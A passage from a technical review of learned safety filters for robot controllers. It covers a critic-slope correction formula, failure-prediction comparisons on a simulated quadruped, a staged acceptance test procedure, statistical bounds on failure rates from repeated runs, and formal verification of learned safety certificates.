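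The filter approximates the critic by a straight line at the proposed action. In the sign convention used so far, let g be the slope there and v the amount by which the proposal exceeds the limit. The limit lets the system use up only part of its safety margin in one step. The corrected action is

a = a₀ − v g / ( |g|² + σ²/λₛ )

Here σ is the disagreement between the critics and λₛ is a penalty on exceeding the limit. If σ is zero, this is the formula from the linear safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. If σ²/λₛ equals |g|², the correction is half as large and half of the predicted excess remains.

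For the same predicted excess, the filter corrects less when the critics disagree more. This avoids large changes based on an unreliable slope, but it also weakens the filter in unfamiliar states. The pessimistic average has the opposite effect, because disagreement usually raises the predicted excess, which increases the correction.

The formula is fast to compute and differentiable, so the task policy can learn through it. Ju and colleagues add a loss that keeps the policy's proposals close to the corrected actions, because the formula's linear approximation is accurate only for small corrections. FAITH's network can in principle learn large corrections, and its loss is designed to move it towards the least harmful action when no action is acceptable. Ju and colleagues' filter uses only the critic's slope at the proposed action, so if that action is at a false minimum of the critic, the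 slope is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged.

The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot that had trained on flat ground. On flat and uneven ground, with noisy actions or sudden pushes, the robot fell less often with this method than with PPO alone or PPO with a learned one-step filter. Looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best overall. With one step the filter often reacted too late, and with 50 it became too cautious.

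In push tests, Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with an earlier fall predictor, SafeFall. The critic misclassified 8.0 per cent of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 17.6 per cent on uneven ground, compared with 16.8 and 24.8 per cent for SafeFall. The critic had a higher false-alarm rate on flat ground, 7.4 per cent against 1.6, but warned about 30 steps before a fall instead of 12. However, they report only 62 per cent accuracy for the critic on flat ground, which doesn't fit error rates of 8 and 7 per cent. The comparison between the predictors is therefore more useful than the individual rates.

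### What each error leads to

The actor can find or miss the critic's minimum, and the critic can underestimate or overestimate harm. The table shows how each combination affects a switching filter.

| | Critic underrates harm | Critic overrates harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor finds the minimum** | Harmful proposals pass. The replacement is often the action whose harm the critic underrates most, so a violation can come without warning. | Safe proposals fail the check, so the system stalls or takes detours. The replacement is still safe if the critic ranks the actions correctly. |
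| **Actor misses the minimum** | Harmful proposals pass. The replacement may avoid the critic's worst mistake by luck, and the actor's shortfall raises the Bellman targets, which hides part of the critic's error. | Both errors raise the scores, so the region that the critic labels safe keeps shrinking. The filter intervenes often, and a poor replacement can cause a violation in a state that was safe. |

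If the critic underestimates harm, a better actor moves the system from the bottom left of the table to the top left, so the designer should repeat the critic's tests after every improvement to the actor. Each test should record task performance as well as violations. Counting violations alone misses the errors in the top right, because a robot that never moves commits no violations.

### An acceptance procedure

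The order of the tests matters because each one helps to interpret the next:

1. **Bracket the actor's shortfall.** Freeze all the networks and use the method described earlier. For a filter network like FAITH's, also check how often its output fails the critic's test when a search finds an action that passes.
2. **Check the critic's calibration.** Compare predicted and observed harm as described earlier, and include the filter's actions. The safety actor controls the later steps of these runs, so without step 1 its mistakes would look like critic errors.
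3. **Run the whole system from near the safe-set boundary.** Choose starts where the critic's minimum is just below zero, and some just above it in case the boundary is in the wrong place. If a run fails, search for a sequence of actions that would have avoided the failure, because the start may have been infeasible.
4. **Run it against an adversary.** Train a disturbance to cause as much harm as possible, as in ISAACS, and replace the task controller with one that proposes harmful actions. Search from many different starts.
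5. **Measure the latency.** Time the full path from sensor to motor on the real computer, and compare the slowest cases with the control period. Then repeat steps 3 and 4 with that delay in the simulator.

The calibration data can also set the margin δ. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) decides when to switch controllers using conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit on future ones. In its simplest form, the designer records how far the critic underrated harm in 999 independent runs, sorts these errors from smallest to largest, and uses the 990th as δ. A new run under the same conditions then has at most a 1 per cent chance of a larger error. But these larger errors may occur mostly in one dangerous kind of state. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) warns that such a guarantee can miss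 a rare and separate group of outcomes. A new margin also changes which states the system visits, so the designer has to collect fresh runs to check it.

Adversarial tests can miss failures too. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) note that gradient-based attacks explore only a small area around their current point. They instead divide the state space into boxes and search for whole regions of failures. On a robot arm with six state variables, a system trained on these regions passed formal verification, while one trained on random samples had not passed after 5,000 training rounds.

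Latency needs a separate test because a correct action can arrive too late, as could happen with CrossSafe on a real robot. Clement and colleagues simulated a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 3 metres per second travels 33 centimetres. They checked the state that their model predicted for the end of the delay.

### How many runs are enough

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in N runs is (1−p)ᴺ. The largest failure rate consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

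(1−p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If k runs fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5 per cent chance. With no failures in 3,000 runs, p is 0.0998 per cent, so the test supports a failure rate below about 0.1 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies this rule to learned controllers and accepts a controller only if the limit is at or below a rate chosen for deployment. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) also treats each run as an independent pass or fail.

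| Failures | Limit after 3,000 runs | Runs needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | about 6,300 |

FAITH's two failures in 4,096 walking episodes support a failure rate below about 0.15 per cent.

These limits hold only for the conditions of the test. If 1 per cent of ordinary starts are near the boundary, about 30 of 3,000 runs will start there. Even if none of those 30 fails, the failure rate near the boundary could still be almost 10 per cent, so step 3 needs its own large sample. The runs also have to be independent. Repeating each of 30 scenes 100 times with almost no variation provides much less evidence than running 3,000 different scenes. The designer should fix the number of runs in advance and restart the count after any change to the networks. Adversarial runs don't belong in this calculation because they aren't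 a random sample of normal use.

The length of a run matters as well. A robot that fails once in 1,000 runs of ten seconds each fails about once every three hours of operation.

### What formal verification would add

None of these tests is a formal certificate, because each covers only a finite number of states and disturbances. A critic that is accurate at all the tested states can still be wrong at untested ones. Formal verification instead proves a property for every state in a given range.

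Clement and colleagues prove two properties of a learned safety value V, for a fixed backup policy:

- if V(s) ≤ 0, then h(s) ≤ 0, so every state in the certified region is safe now;
- if V(s) ≤ 0, then V(s′) ≤ 0, where s′ is the state that follows the backup policy's action.

The filter accepts a proposed action only if it keeps the next state in the certified region, and otherwise uses the backup policy. Either way the system stays in the region, so it is safe at every later step.

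This proof only has to show that the backup policy's action is good enough in each state, so it does not require the critic's minimum. A suboptimal backup policy makes the certified region smaller, but the proof remains valid. A trained safety actor could serve as the backup policy if it is small enough to verify.

The main obstacle to certification is the size of the network and the system. Clement and colleagues mostly used value networks with two layers of 32 units, on systems with two to six state variables. On a pendulum, the certified region contained 97 per cent of the states from which the backup policy stays safe. The figure was 70 per cent on the robot arm and 45 per cent on a cart with a pole. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead restricts the filter to a quadratic program, whose structure makes a proof possible after training.

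A proof also covers only the model it uses. Clement and colleagues verify a neural approximation of the motion under the backup policy, and their guarantee assumes that this approximation is exact. Their verified model for a small racing car also treats the width of the free corridor as constant. In a more realistic simulation with disturbances and a steering delay, the car hit an obstacle in four of five runs under the backup policy alone. It had no collisions in five runs with the complete filter, which also brakes when the predicted state leaves the certified region. By the formula above, five runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent.
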